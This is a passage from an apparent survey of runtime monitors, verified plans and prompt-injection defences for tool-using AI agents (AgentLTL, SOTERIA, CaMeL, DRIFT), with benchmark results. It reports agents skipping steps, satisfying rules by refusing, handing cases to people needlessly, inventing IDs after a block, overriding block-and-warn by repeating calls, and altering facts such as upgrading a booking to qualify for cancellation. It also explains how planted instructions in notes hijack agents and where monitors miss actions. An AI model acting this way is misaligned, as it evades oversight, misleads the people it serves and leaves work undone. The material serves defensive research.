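| The agent takes the right branch and not the forbidden one | 2 |
| Arguments that come straight from the instructions | 1.5 |
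| The order of the whole sequence of calls | 4 |
| The order of particular pairs of calls | 3 |
| How often the agent calls each tool | 3 |
| Exact arguments, including computed ones | 1 |

Exact arguments have a low weight so that one early arithmetic error does not ruin the whole score. The weights would be odd for other tasks. A double payment breaks one constraint on the number of calls, with a weight of 3, whereas two harmless steps in the wrong order break the sequence constraint, with a weight of 4, and perhaps a pair constraint as well. Paying the wrong account might break only a constraint with a weight of 1. Like fitness, the score does not reliably reflect how serious an error is, although its weights are at least visible.

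#### The benchmark

The test tasks come from twelve templates, such as a loop that runs until a total reaches a target, or a list in which odd and even numbers need different treatment. The tools do fixed integer arithmetic and have uninformative names like "tool_a", so a model cannot guess the procedure from the names. Each task needs between 2 and 50 tool calls. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly, and the constraints come from that one recorded run.

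That makes the specification closer to a plan than to a task model. The difference hardly matters for arithmetic puzzles with one prescribed sequence of steps, but it would matter for invoices.

Seven language models did 360 runs in each of three settings. In the baseline, the program only scored the finished trace. Under "block-and-warn", it stopped a call that broke a constraint and sent the agent the reason. Under "soft-block", it also ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

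| Model | Compliance, baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% |
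| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% |

Following the procedure and answering correctly did not always go together. Qwen3-Next-80B mostly followed the procedure but got fewer than half the answers right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right 94% of the time but met only 15% of its constraints on the order of the whole sequence. Order was the weakest layer for every model. Elkoussy and Perez think many of these failures come from models taking shortcuts when the full procedure becomes demanding, for example by sending several calls at once instead of one after another.

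Whether such a shortcut is a fault depends on the work. Elkoussy and Perez argue that a medical agent that skips a check for dangerous drug combinations acts wrongly even if its recommendation turns out right, and the same goes for paying before matching. But if an agent opens two purchase orders at once, nobody is worse off. A monitor cannot tell these cases apart unless the specification constrains the order of steps only where it matters.

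#### Blocking a call

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, but answers improved by only about two percentage points on average. Ending the run was riskier because a stopped agent cannot recover from a mistake, and it left three models below their own baselines. A warning works better if it includes the remedy. *MENTOR* (2026), a later system, checks temporal rules before each call. If a prerequisite is missing, it blocks the call and names the missing step. Xerox's copier could only display another instruction, which users often mistook for progress.

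An agent can override block-and-warn, which matters for payments. If its very next call repeats the blocked one exactly, the program treats this as a deliberate override and lets it through. Elkoussy and Perez report that models rarely did this, but block-and-warn is still unsuitable for a rule that must hold against an agent that tries to get around it. The framework has a stricter level for such rules, a hard stop, which Elkoussy and Perez did not test.

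Blocking cannot prevent an omission, such as an agent's failure to file a record. It can also do harm by stopping an agent partway through a task, for example after money has left one account but before it reaches the other. Proving a plan correct before execution would avoid some of these half-finished tasks. Elkoussy and Perez tested blocking only on arithmetic tools, where nothing needs undoing.

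#### Training on the same rules

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simplified tasks. Compliance made up half the reward, and the rest came from correct answers and closeness to the recorded run. On the full benchmark, the model's share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57% and its compliance from 0.56 to 0.78, while its average number of calls fell from about 50 to 9. It also improved on two patterns absent from training, from 8% to 46% correct. One template, with branches inside nested loops, stayed at zero.

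Elkoussy and Perez see an advantage in using one specification for measuring, enforcing and training, because the three cannot become inconsistent. For an overseer, this creates a risk that the experiments do not test. If the specification omits the comparison of bank accounts, training will not teach the agent to make it, and a monitor that uses the same specification will not detect that it is missing. Elkoussy and Perez say that they did not study how errors in the constraints affect scores and training.

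Another experiment shows that an agent can satisfy a rule without doing its task. Models answered questions about where to find functions in 16 Python projects, and the rule required every name, path or number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. Stricter instructions made the models follow the rule more often, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which satisfy the rule because they contain nothing to check. Similarly, an agent that never makes a payment complies with "no payment before the match".

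### Letting a language model read the log instead

Writing temporal formulas is tedious, and many developers would rather give another language model the log and a list of rules in plain English. Alamdari and colleagues tested how well this works by generating artificial logs in which each step mentions an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, then asking models whether a log satisfied a rule such as "eventually A, and at some point after that B". Half of the logs satisfied the rule. Because the events had no connection to real business, the models could not rely on guesses such as that a payment probably follows an invoice.

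They then made the problem harder in three ways:

- They increased the distance between A and B from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and fell almost to guessing. The strongest models coped with the simple rule but lost accuracy in much the same way on a rule with several nested conditions.
- They raised the number of rules the model had to check at once from 1 to 20. Accuracy fell for smaller models on simple rules, and for the strongest models as well on complex ones.
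- They added more entities to each step as distractors, with a similar result.

For an overseer, the distance between related steps is the most worrying of these. An approval and the payment that depends on it may be hundreds of tool calls apart. A formal monitor can still check the rule because it keeps track of what remains to be checked.

A monitor still needs a record of which events happened, but logs often contain free text. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use a language model to label each step (did the agent greet the customer, did it confirm the order) and a formal monitor to check the rules against the labels. They compared this method with language models that judged the whole log, using 40 runs in each of three simulated settings: truck deliveries, cooking and school science. Small labelling models paired with the monitor did better than the largest models judging alone, including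 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had more trouble reasoning about the order of events than recognising them.

The comparison somewhat favours the formal method. The researchers used their own monitor with perfect labels to set the right answers, while the judges worked from English versions of the rules, so any difference between the English and the formula counted against the judge. The models also had no tools in the tests with artificial logs, and a judge that could write a short program might do much better. Later models will probably manage longer distances. But a formal monitor with correct labels makes no mistakes about order at any distance, so there is little reason to use a language model to check order.

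Errors can still enter through the labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are sound only if the labelling is perfect. This is again the problem of mapping actions to nodes. If the labeller misses the payment inside a script, rule 3 is never triggered. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, similarly uses fixed rules for the order of operations and a language model to help assess the rest of the process. A language model seems right for that part, since no formula can determine whether an agent has promised a customer too much.

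These results support machine-readable rules more strongly than they support a full task model, because every rule in the experiments could work without a tree of goals above it.

### A process model that can change during the run

AgentLTL evaluates each run against a specification written before the run starts, which Elkoussy and Perez list as one of its limitations. When the supplier Hartmann merges into Velio, for example, a fixed specification cannot accommodate the extra checks. In June 2026, the IBM researchers Fournier and Limonad proposed a model that can change in permitted ways. Their paper, *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, describes CUGA FLO, which puts agents around an ordinary workflow engine.

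The engine holds the BPMN diagram and determines which step comes next. At set points, it calls on an agent to carry out a task, choose a branch, or decide whether the process should continue as drawn. For this last decision, a designer attaches a "hook" with a written policy to an arrow in the diagram. When the run reaches that arrow, the engine pauses and a language model reads the policy, the history of the run and the list of remaining tasks. The model then picks one of seven actions: continue, skip the next step, jump to any later task, swap two steps, remove a step, add a step, or end the process. A separate program checks the action against a list of permitted types and replaces a prohibited action with a safe default such as "continue".

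In a loan example, one task checks the applicant's credit. A score above 0.6 leads to "give loan", and any other score leads to "send rejection". Applicant 4321 scores 0.82, so the branch to the loan is correct. But the hook on that arrow has a policy that this applicant is under a regulatory restriction, so the language model jumps to the rejection without anyone having to redraw the diagram.

An unusual case can then stay inside the process. For the Velio invoice, a hook before the payment could add the step "confirm the new account with the contact on file", and the log would record the added step and the policy behind it. With a fixed diagram, the designer must foresee the merger, or the case goes to a person or fails. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed diagrams. In its SemTalk system, the diagram alone determines order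 and branches, and an agent decides only how to do its assigned activity. The overseer of such a system always knows what the reference is, though it may be wrong for a particular case.

The strict part of CUGA FLO's control is coarse. In the loan example, the list prohibits skipping the next step but permits jumping to any later task, which can skip that step and several more. The list also applies to types of action rather than particular steps, so a company cannot use it to let an agent skip filing but not approval. The written policy can make that distinction, but a language model interprets it, and Fournier and Limonad concede that they cannot guarantee the model will comply. A precondition on the payment itself, like the one in the W3C version of the invoice tree, would still apply wherever the agent jumped from.

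They describe departures from the process as physically impossible, because the engine executes the diagram. This is true of the current diagram. If a hook has just removed the approval step, a run without approval would have a fitness of 1 against the new diagram. To measure how far a run departed from the original diagram, an overseer has to align the trace with that original. Even this alignment would not detect the loan override, because the original diagram allows the path "check credit, send rejection". Only a check that includes the score of 0.82 would show that the rejection was unusual.

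Fournier and Limonad give two example runs and no measurements, so it is unknown how often the language model would choose a bad change or refuse a good one. Permissions and policies can also change at any time, and the changes apply immediately to cases already in progress. The log would therefore need to keep the version in force at each decision. Otherwise, an auditor may judge a payment by a policy written after the payment was made.

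## Verified plans for agents that follow company procedures (SOTERIA)

Blocking a bad tool call can leave an agent halfway through a task with no permitted way to finish it. *The Verifier Tax*, by Tanmay Sah and colleagues, suggests that this can happen often. A monitor stopped up to 94% of the forbidden actions of agents that served simulated customers, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and without a violation. After a block, they tended to try another forbidden route, such as making up a customer's ID. Nobody has replicated these figures, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), rates the evidence for them as very low in certainty.

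Researchers at Princeton University and the software company Snowflake built *SOTERIA* to avoid this problem (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026). For each request, a language model writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that the plan obeys the company's rules before the agent calls any tool. The plan stays in use while the agent works. SOTERIA is designed for work with written procedures, such as changing a flight booking or handling a return.

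### From a policy document to rules and sub-plans

A company has to set the system up once for each kind of work. A language model reads the policy document and the descriptions of the tools, then drafts formal statements of two kinds. A tool contract applies to a single call. It consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the result: a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number in return. A policy rule connects several calls. The airline in the paper's main example does not cancel a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it, and the rule for this reads, in plain words:

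```
for every call c to Cancel-Resv
there is a call d to No-Flown such that
    d came before c,
    d and c have the same reservation number, and
    d returned "true"
```

The last two conditions prevent an agent from checking the wrong reservation, or from getting the answer "false" and cancelling anyway. Rules can also specify where a value must come from. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the reservation, so the agent cannot invent it.

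People then check the drafts, write any missing rules by hand, and go through the policy clause by clause. Every clause about changing data that a program could enforce from the tool calls needs at least one formula. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. A real company's manuals are probably longer and less consistent than a benchmark's policy.

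The human check matters because formal statements written by language models often look right but are wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was correct in only 24.8%. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write safety rules for household robots in *AgentSpec*, and the rules caught about 71% of the hazards. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but wrong rules are still hard to tell from correct ones.

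Each standard procedure, such as cancelling or refunding, becomes a reusable sub-plan. Language models help write these too, and the verifier checks them in advance. Each sub-plan has its own contract, which lists the inputs it needs and guarantees that it will either complete the request or safely refuse it. The planner can therefore use a sub-plan like a tool. For "cancel my reservation and refund me", it puts the cancellation sub-plan before the refund sub-plan without working out the details of either.

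This is decomposition in Annett's sense, and the contract serves much the same purpose as his input and feedback. But where the decomposition stops depends largely on the policy document rather than on Annett and Duncan's stopping rule. If the document covers a risky step only briefly, the sub-plan may lack detail on that step too.

Counting a refusal as a proper outcome is useful for monitoring, because an agent that correctly turns a customer down has not deviated from procedure. The contracts for company agents in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) likewise accept a class of outcomes that includes qualified abstentions and escalations.

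### A cancellation plan that fails its check

A SOTERIA plan is a "guarded transition system", a kind of flow chart. Its states are the stages of the procedure, and each transition between states includes at most one tool call. When a state has several outgoing transitions, conditions called guards determine which one the agent can take, based on the data collected so far. The plan ends either in an accepting state, where the agent has finished the task, or in a halting state, where it cannot safely continue.

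Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation RES123, and the policy allows this only if the passenger has not flown any part of it and booked within the last 24 hours. (The benchmark's full policy has further grounds for cancelling, such as a business-class ticket.) The planner's first attempt looks roughly like this:

```
LOOKUP        resv = Get-Resv("RES123")              → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = Hours-Diff(booking time, now)    → CHECK_RULES
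CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                           → DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                              → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     Cancel-Resv("RES123")                  → DONE

accepting: DONE        halting: NOT_PERMITTED
```

An automated verifier called Dafny examines this plan without running any of the tools. For each state it works out everything that must be true of the plan's variables by that point, using the guards and the postconditions of earlier calls. It then makes three checks:

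1. The known facts must guarantee the precondition of every tool call.
2. The plan must not get stuck. Some run must be able to reach each state, and at every branch at least one guard must hold. This plan passes, because the booking is either at most 24 hours old or older. If the second guard were "hrs > 48", a booking made 30 hours ago would have no way forward.
3. Every policy rule must hold on every path. The verifier builds an imaginary log of the calls along each path, with their order, inputs and results, and tests the rules wherever the path ends.

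The plan fails the third check. On the path to DONE, the log contains a call to Cancel-Resv and none to No-Flown. The verifier reports which rule failed, and the planner tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. A repaired plan could go from LOOKUP to these two states:

```
CHECK_FLOWN    ok = No-Flown("RES123")               → FLOWN_RESULT
FLOWN_RESULT   if ok                                 → CHECK_AGE
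               otherwise                             → NOT_PERMITTED
```

The second state is necessary because the rule requires No-Flown to return "true". A plan that called No-Flown but ignored the answer would also fail.

A monitor that checks temporal rules during the run would have stopped this cancellation only when the agent attempted it, and by then the agent might already have bought the customer a replacement flight.

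*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that older software verification methods do not transfer directly to agents, because an agent's instructions are prompts and its behaviour varies between runs. SOTERIA avoids this problem by verifying the plan, which is a small program. The proof depends on the tool contracts, so if No-Flown reads from an outdated database, a verified plan can still cancel a trip that has already begun. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the plan.

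### An agent that may leave the plan but not the rules

While the agent works, it sees the plan as a worklist that shrinks as results arrive. If Hours-Diff returns 26, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears and only the refusal remains. The worklist is only guidance for the agent, which still chooses its own tool calls.

A separate program, the SpecMonitor, enforces the rules. Before each call, it checks the tool's precondition, adds the proposed call to the trace, and tests the relevant rules against that extended trace. If the agent tries to cancel without checking whether any flights have been flown, the monitor blocks the call and returns an instruction to run No-Flown first. It allows the cancellation once No-Flown has returned "true". The monitor also compares each result with the tool's postcondition and ends the run if they disagree, because a mismatch means the contract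 is wrong and the proof can't be trusted. When the task ends, it checks for duties the agent hasn't fulfilled.

The monitor doesn't depend on the plan. If the planner runs out of retries without producing a fully verified plan, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified one, adds warnings about the unproved rules, and still enforces all of them. In a conversation, the planner also writes a new plan after each customer message, so it can use information that wasn't in the first request. The rules stay the same throughout, so they are a more stable reference than the plan.

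For high-stakes work there is a strict mode. It accepts only fully verified plans and blocks any call that the plan does not allow at the current state. The two modes differ on calls that no rule mentions:

| The agent's call during a cancellation | Default mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels without checking for flown flights | Blocked | Blocked |
| Looks up a second reservation that the customer also asked about | Allowed | Blocked |
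| Opens the payroll folder, which no rule mentions | Allowed | Blocked |

The second row is He and colleagues' own example. By default, SOTERIA treats a call that the plan does not cover as acceptable, while strict mode treats it as a deviation. An overseer would want to see such calls listed separately. That should be easy to add, since the system already tracks where the agent is in the plan and which rules apply. But He and colleagues built the worklist for the agent and did not show it to human overseers in their experiments.

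### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested the default mode on 50 airline tasks and 114 online-shop tasks from the benchmark suite τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer. They added 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs, choosing those that involve files, documents and the command line. Four language models did each task once under SOTERIA and once under each of four alternatives:

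- No guardrail: the agent has the policy in its instructions and nothing checks its calls.
- NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia: a language model judges each call against the policy.
- AgentSpec: each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. Wang and colleagues give the example of a money transfer. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must ask the user before paying.
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, by Bhardwaj (2026): contracts contain preconditions, conditions that must hold throughout, limits on actions, and recovery steps. Some constraints are hard, while the agent may break soft ones if it recovers within a set number of steps.

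SOTERIA had no violations in any of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Under the alternatives, the share of tasks without a violation never exceeded 93%. The next table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, with the best of the four alternatives after the slash:

| Model | Airline | Online shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% / 50% | 35% / 20% | 12% / 2% |
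| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% / 36% | 46% / 39% | 16% / 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% / 30% | 56% / 32% | 9% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% / 56% | 90% / 47% | 19% / 12% |

In the online shop, much of the gain for Opus came from getting the agent to act. Without a guardrail, it made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required a change. In one task it identified the customer, the order and the product in eleven calls, then handed the case to a person instead of making the exchange. With a plan that specified the next step, it always made the change. This is a clear benefit if the rules are complete, but if they aren't, some of those referrals would have given a person the chance to notice the problem.

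The two weaker results for the alternatives deserve some caution. He et al. translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format, and AgentSpec let through 7 to 21 violations on the airline tasks. But AgentSpec's conditions can be Python functions that read the whole trace, so some of those violations may come from the translation rather than from AgentSpec's limits. Bhardwaj reports 88 to 100% compliance with hard constraints on his own benchmark, whereas in He et al.'s tests 52 to 90% of airline tasks under his system were free of violations. The two measures differ, but systems often do worse in tests run by a competitor.

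The airline results also don't show the collapse that Sah and colleagues found. With AgentSpec blocking calls but without a verified plan, the models still completed 26 to 56% of the tasks without a violation, and three of the four did better than they had with no guardrail.

#### What the plan adds

To find out which parts matter, the researchers added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
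|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the monitor as well | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying the plan made little difference by itself, since the agents were free to ignore it. Most of the improvement came with the monitor. The plan may help an agent recover after a block, as He and colleagues argue, but the comparison doesn't show whether it does because it never tests their monitor without a plan. AgentSpec is the nearest substitute for that missing configuration. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, with five runs each and only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged about four per run.

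The evidence for decomposition is stronger. With sub-plans, the planner produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write a single plan. The median plan shrank from 11 states to 8, and the share of plans verified on the first attempt rose from 23% to 49%. The remaining failures were mostly syntax errors, which are easier to repair than a missing step.

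SOTERIA plans after every message on the airline and shop tasks, which made it cost about 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as an agent without a guardrail. Its highest average cost was 80 cents per task, for Opus on the airline tasks. On Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, SOTERIA cost less than the unguarded agent for all four models.

### Why zero violations was likely from the start

The monitor blocks calls that would break the formal rules, and the evaluation counts violations of the same rules. A count of zero therefore mainly shows that the monitor works, except for duties that come after a call, such as reading a file back after writing it. The count doesn't measure whether the rules match the airline's policy, and they differ from it in several places.

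The policy pays passengers 100 dollars each for a cancelled flight and 50 dollars each for a delayed one. The formula allows either amount in either case, so an agent could give a family of four 400 dollars for a delay instead of 200 without violating it. The formal rule also allows cancellation of any insured booking, while the paper's longer cancellation plan allows cancellation on the ground of insurance only if the customer is ill or the weather is bad.

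A third gap is that an agent can change the facts to fit a rule, much as a clerk might split a large order in two to stay under an approval limit. In one airline task, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, and say their monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent hadn't checked for flown flights. But if the agent had made that check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, none of the 24 rules would have stopped the cancellation.

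The researchers also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. A company should do this too, since real runs reveal gaps that nobody notices in a document. But the final score then reflects rules that were adjusted after people had seen how the agents behaved. The test would be more convincing if other people wrote the rules or compared the traces with the original policy.

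### Less regular work

Toolathlon is the benchmark closest to open-ended work, and SOTERIA's success rates there are between 9.3% and 18.6%. These are higher than the alternatives' rates partly because many of the Toolathlon rules are general habits, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and breaking one counts as a violation. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks, but only 5 without breaking a rule. With SOTERIA it completed 8, all without a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the violations would have caused, and some, such as failing to reread a correct file, cause none.

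General rules about tools are also hard to write well. One rule forbids any terminal command that contains both "rm" (the usual command for deleting files) and a protected file ending such as ".csv". As written, it blocks a harmless script called "transform.py" if the command also names a .csv file, because "transform" contains "rm". But it allows a Python command that deletes the same file with "os.remove". This is the problem of mapping actions to nodes again, and a proof about the plan does not solve it.

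SOTERIA's plans are also limited for such work because the verifier rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier state. A plan can still repeat a step for each item in a list, and it can ask a language model to make a choice under a stated condition, such as picking flights with enough seats. But if the task is to find out why supplier costs went up, a plan could cover collecting the figures, but not a search that continues until the agent finds the cause.

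## A plan fixed from the user's request before outside data is read (CaMeL)

SOTERIA can check a cancellation because the airline has written down when passengers may cancel. Many requests to an office assistant aren't covered by any such document. Suppose someone types "send the budget report to whoever asked for it in Tuesday's meeting notes". The company has no procedure for this request, which may never come up again, so the request itself is the only statement of what the agent should do.

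If the agent reads the notes before settling on its steps, it may find a sentence that looks like an instruction and carry it out. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection when somebody has planted the sentence on purpose. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the steps before any model has read the notes.

### From a request to a program

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, an arrangement that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A "privileged" model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and never sees what the tools return. A "quarantined" model extracts facts from outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. For the budget report, the program might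 be:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes-tuesday")
address = extract("E-mail address of the person who
                   asked for the budget report", notes)
report  = read_file("budget-report")
send_email(to=address, subject="Budget report",
           attachment=report)
```

The call to "extract" goes to the quarantined model. A sentence in the notes about deleting a folder may mislead that model, but the model can only return a value for "address", and no line of the program deletes anything.

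The interpreter also labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Suppose the whole department can open the notes, but only Amira, Ben and Carla can open the report:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | A file that several people edit | The department |
| address | The notes, through the quarantined model | The department |
| report | A file in the finance folder | Amira, Ben and Carla |
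| "Budget report" (the subject line) | The program itself | Anyone |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call and the labels on its arguments, then allows or denies it. A sensible policy here lets an attachment go only to people who may already read it. If Carla asked for the report, the e-mail goes out. If somebody has changed the address in the notes to an outsider's, the interpreter refuses. But if somebody has replaced Carla's address with Ben's, the report goes to Ben, because he may already read it. A stricter policy could require the address to come from the user, but it would also block every run in which nobody has tampered with the notes, because the user asked the agent to find the address there.

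### A task model that the agent cannot leave

The program is a task model for one request, since it contains subtasks, an order and conditions in machine-readable form. It can branch, for example to tell the user if nobody in the notes asked for the report. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside data can influence which branch a run takes but cannot add a branch.

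SOTERIA's agent could ignore its worklist, but CaMeL's interpreter executes the program directly, so every tool call matches a node and comes in the planned order. An overseer who reads the program knows which tools the agent may call, though not who will receive the e-mail. When the circumstances don't fit the program, the agent can't improvise, so it either fails or carries out planned steps that are wrong for the situation.

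*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an agent under attack with a reference agent that follows a fixed plan. It counts a disclosure as a breach only if the reference agent would not have made it. Sending the report to Carla is not a breach, because the reference agent would send it too.

All this assumes that the plan is right. If two people asked for the report, the program above will probably send it to only one of them, and CaMeL has no step that compares the program with what the user meant. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a partial check by testing the program against temporal rules before it runs. It derives some of these rules from the request, such as that a requested action must take place. But the software that derives them also has to interpret the request, and may misread it in the same way as the planner.

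A fixed program also does not ensure that the values are right. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, one agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program that had called it continued. This is another of Suchman's garden paths. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that an attacker may influence the wording of a message drafted by the quarantined model even if every step is correct.

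The protection can also fail when one agent delegates to another. If the first agent's program copies extracted text into its request, the second agent plans from that text as if a user had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter keep tool results out of the instructions.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results on it for the small model GPT-4o-mini. Without a defence, the agent completed 64% of the tasks when there were no attacks, and 31% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only about 38% of the tasks and used roughly seven times as many tokens (the units of text that model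 providers charge for).

Two other reruns support the same conclusion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successful attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies switched on, about half as many as without them. All three teams were presenting their own defences, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best result.

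On a benchmark about industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced success rates less for stronger models. The average drop was 21.6 percentage points across five models, but 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They used no policies, so the drop came from the fixed program alone. CaMeL's benefit may also be shrinking, since GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in their version of AgentDojo without any defence. They caution against concluding much from this result because stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public test.

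Most of the failures they examined occurred because the program was fixed before any data was read. The need for another step often became clear only after a tool returned its result. A better planner could have written branches for some of these cases, but in other tasks no planner can know the steps in advance. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an e-mail from the boss and do whatever it says. Only the e-mail contains the steps, and CaMeL is designed to stop e-mails from determining which steps the agent takes.

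#### How common such tasks are

Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on the benchmark. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) classifies the tasks in WebArena, a set of jobs on simulated websites. Ordinary code is enough for 81% of them, the other 19% also need a model to interpret text, and none need steps that the agent can learn only during the run. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count 6 tasks that need such steps among AgentDojo's 97. They then built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require new planning during the run and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first.

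With CaMeL, none of the four models in the researchers' main comparison completed any of the 60 tasks. Without a defence, the three commercial models completed 52 to 60% of them. This shows that CaMeL can't do such work, but not how common such work is in an office, because the researchers chose the tasks for this property. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out an obvious way to get permission for an unplanned step.

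With GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo was about 25 points below that of the undefended agent, a gap of some 24 tasks. The six tasks that require new planning can explain only a quarter of that gap. The rest probably includes many tasks where a correct program was possible but the model wrote a bad one. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planner must write code to handle results it has never seen.

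Chow and colleagues show how much good preparation can help. Their system, Baya, also fixes a program before it reads a live website. However, the researchers first wrote a documented interface for each site by hand, and the model tests its program on simulated responses. Baya completed 78% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 67% for an agent that had the same interface but chose its actions one by one. Baya took 327 seconds per task, and the other agent took 87.

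If a program fails on the live site, Baya's planner may rewrite it up to three times. The planner receives the old program and error messages from trusted software, such as a message that a search field doesn't exist, but no page content. CaMeL also has a retry loop, and *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises it for treating each new attempt as free of outside influence even though the attempt depends on earlier error messages. Baya's rule is stricter, but it limits what a rewrite can fix, because a program that buys the wrong headphones without raising an error never triggers one.

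Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need much longer programs, because the planner has to allow for pop-ups, login pages and buttons in unexpected places. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 213 lines and 40 branches per program, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. Even with these fallbacks, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. An overseer can check the budget-report program at a glance, but checking a program with 40 branches would take considerable effort.

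### DRIFT and plans that change during the run

DRIFT, like CaMeL, starts with a planner that reads only the user's request. The planner writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the request, with a checklist for the inputs of each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist rules out one from London to New York. But the agent still chooses its own actions as it reads outside data, and a validator compares each proposed call with the plan.

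If a call isn't in the plan, the validator looks at what kind of call it is. It approves anything that only reads data. If the call changes data or affects a third party, a language model judges whether it serves the user's request. If so, the validator adds the call to the plan. Otherwise it asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the experiments. For the budget report, the two systems would treat unplanned steps like this:

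| Step missing from the original plan | CaMeL | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up Carla in the staff directory, because the notes give only her name | Impossible, so the task fails | Approved as reading |
| Opens the payroll folder | Impossible | Approved as reading |
| E-mails Carla to ask which version she wants | Impossible | Depends on the model's judgement |
| Sends the report to a second address | Impossible | Depends on the model's judgement |

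DRIFT also has a filter that removes instructions from tool results if they conflict with the user's request. Li and colleagues added the components one at a time on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o-mini:

| Configuration | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that the validator can revise | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
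| Revisable plan and filter | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

Allowing revisions recovered three quarters of the tasks that the fixed plan had lost, but successful attacks rose from 2.1% to 5.4%. Adding the filter brought successful attacks below the fixed plan's level, but the filter is a language model judging text that an attacker may have written. On tasks of three or more steps, the fixed plan's success rate dropped sharply, while the revisable plan's stayed steady.

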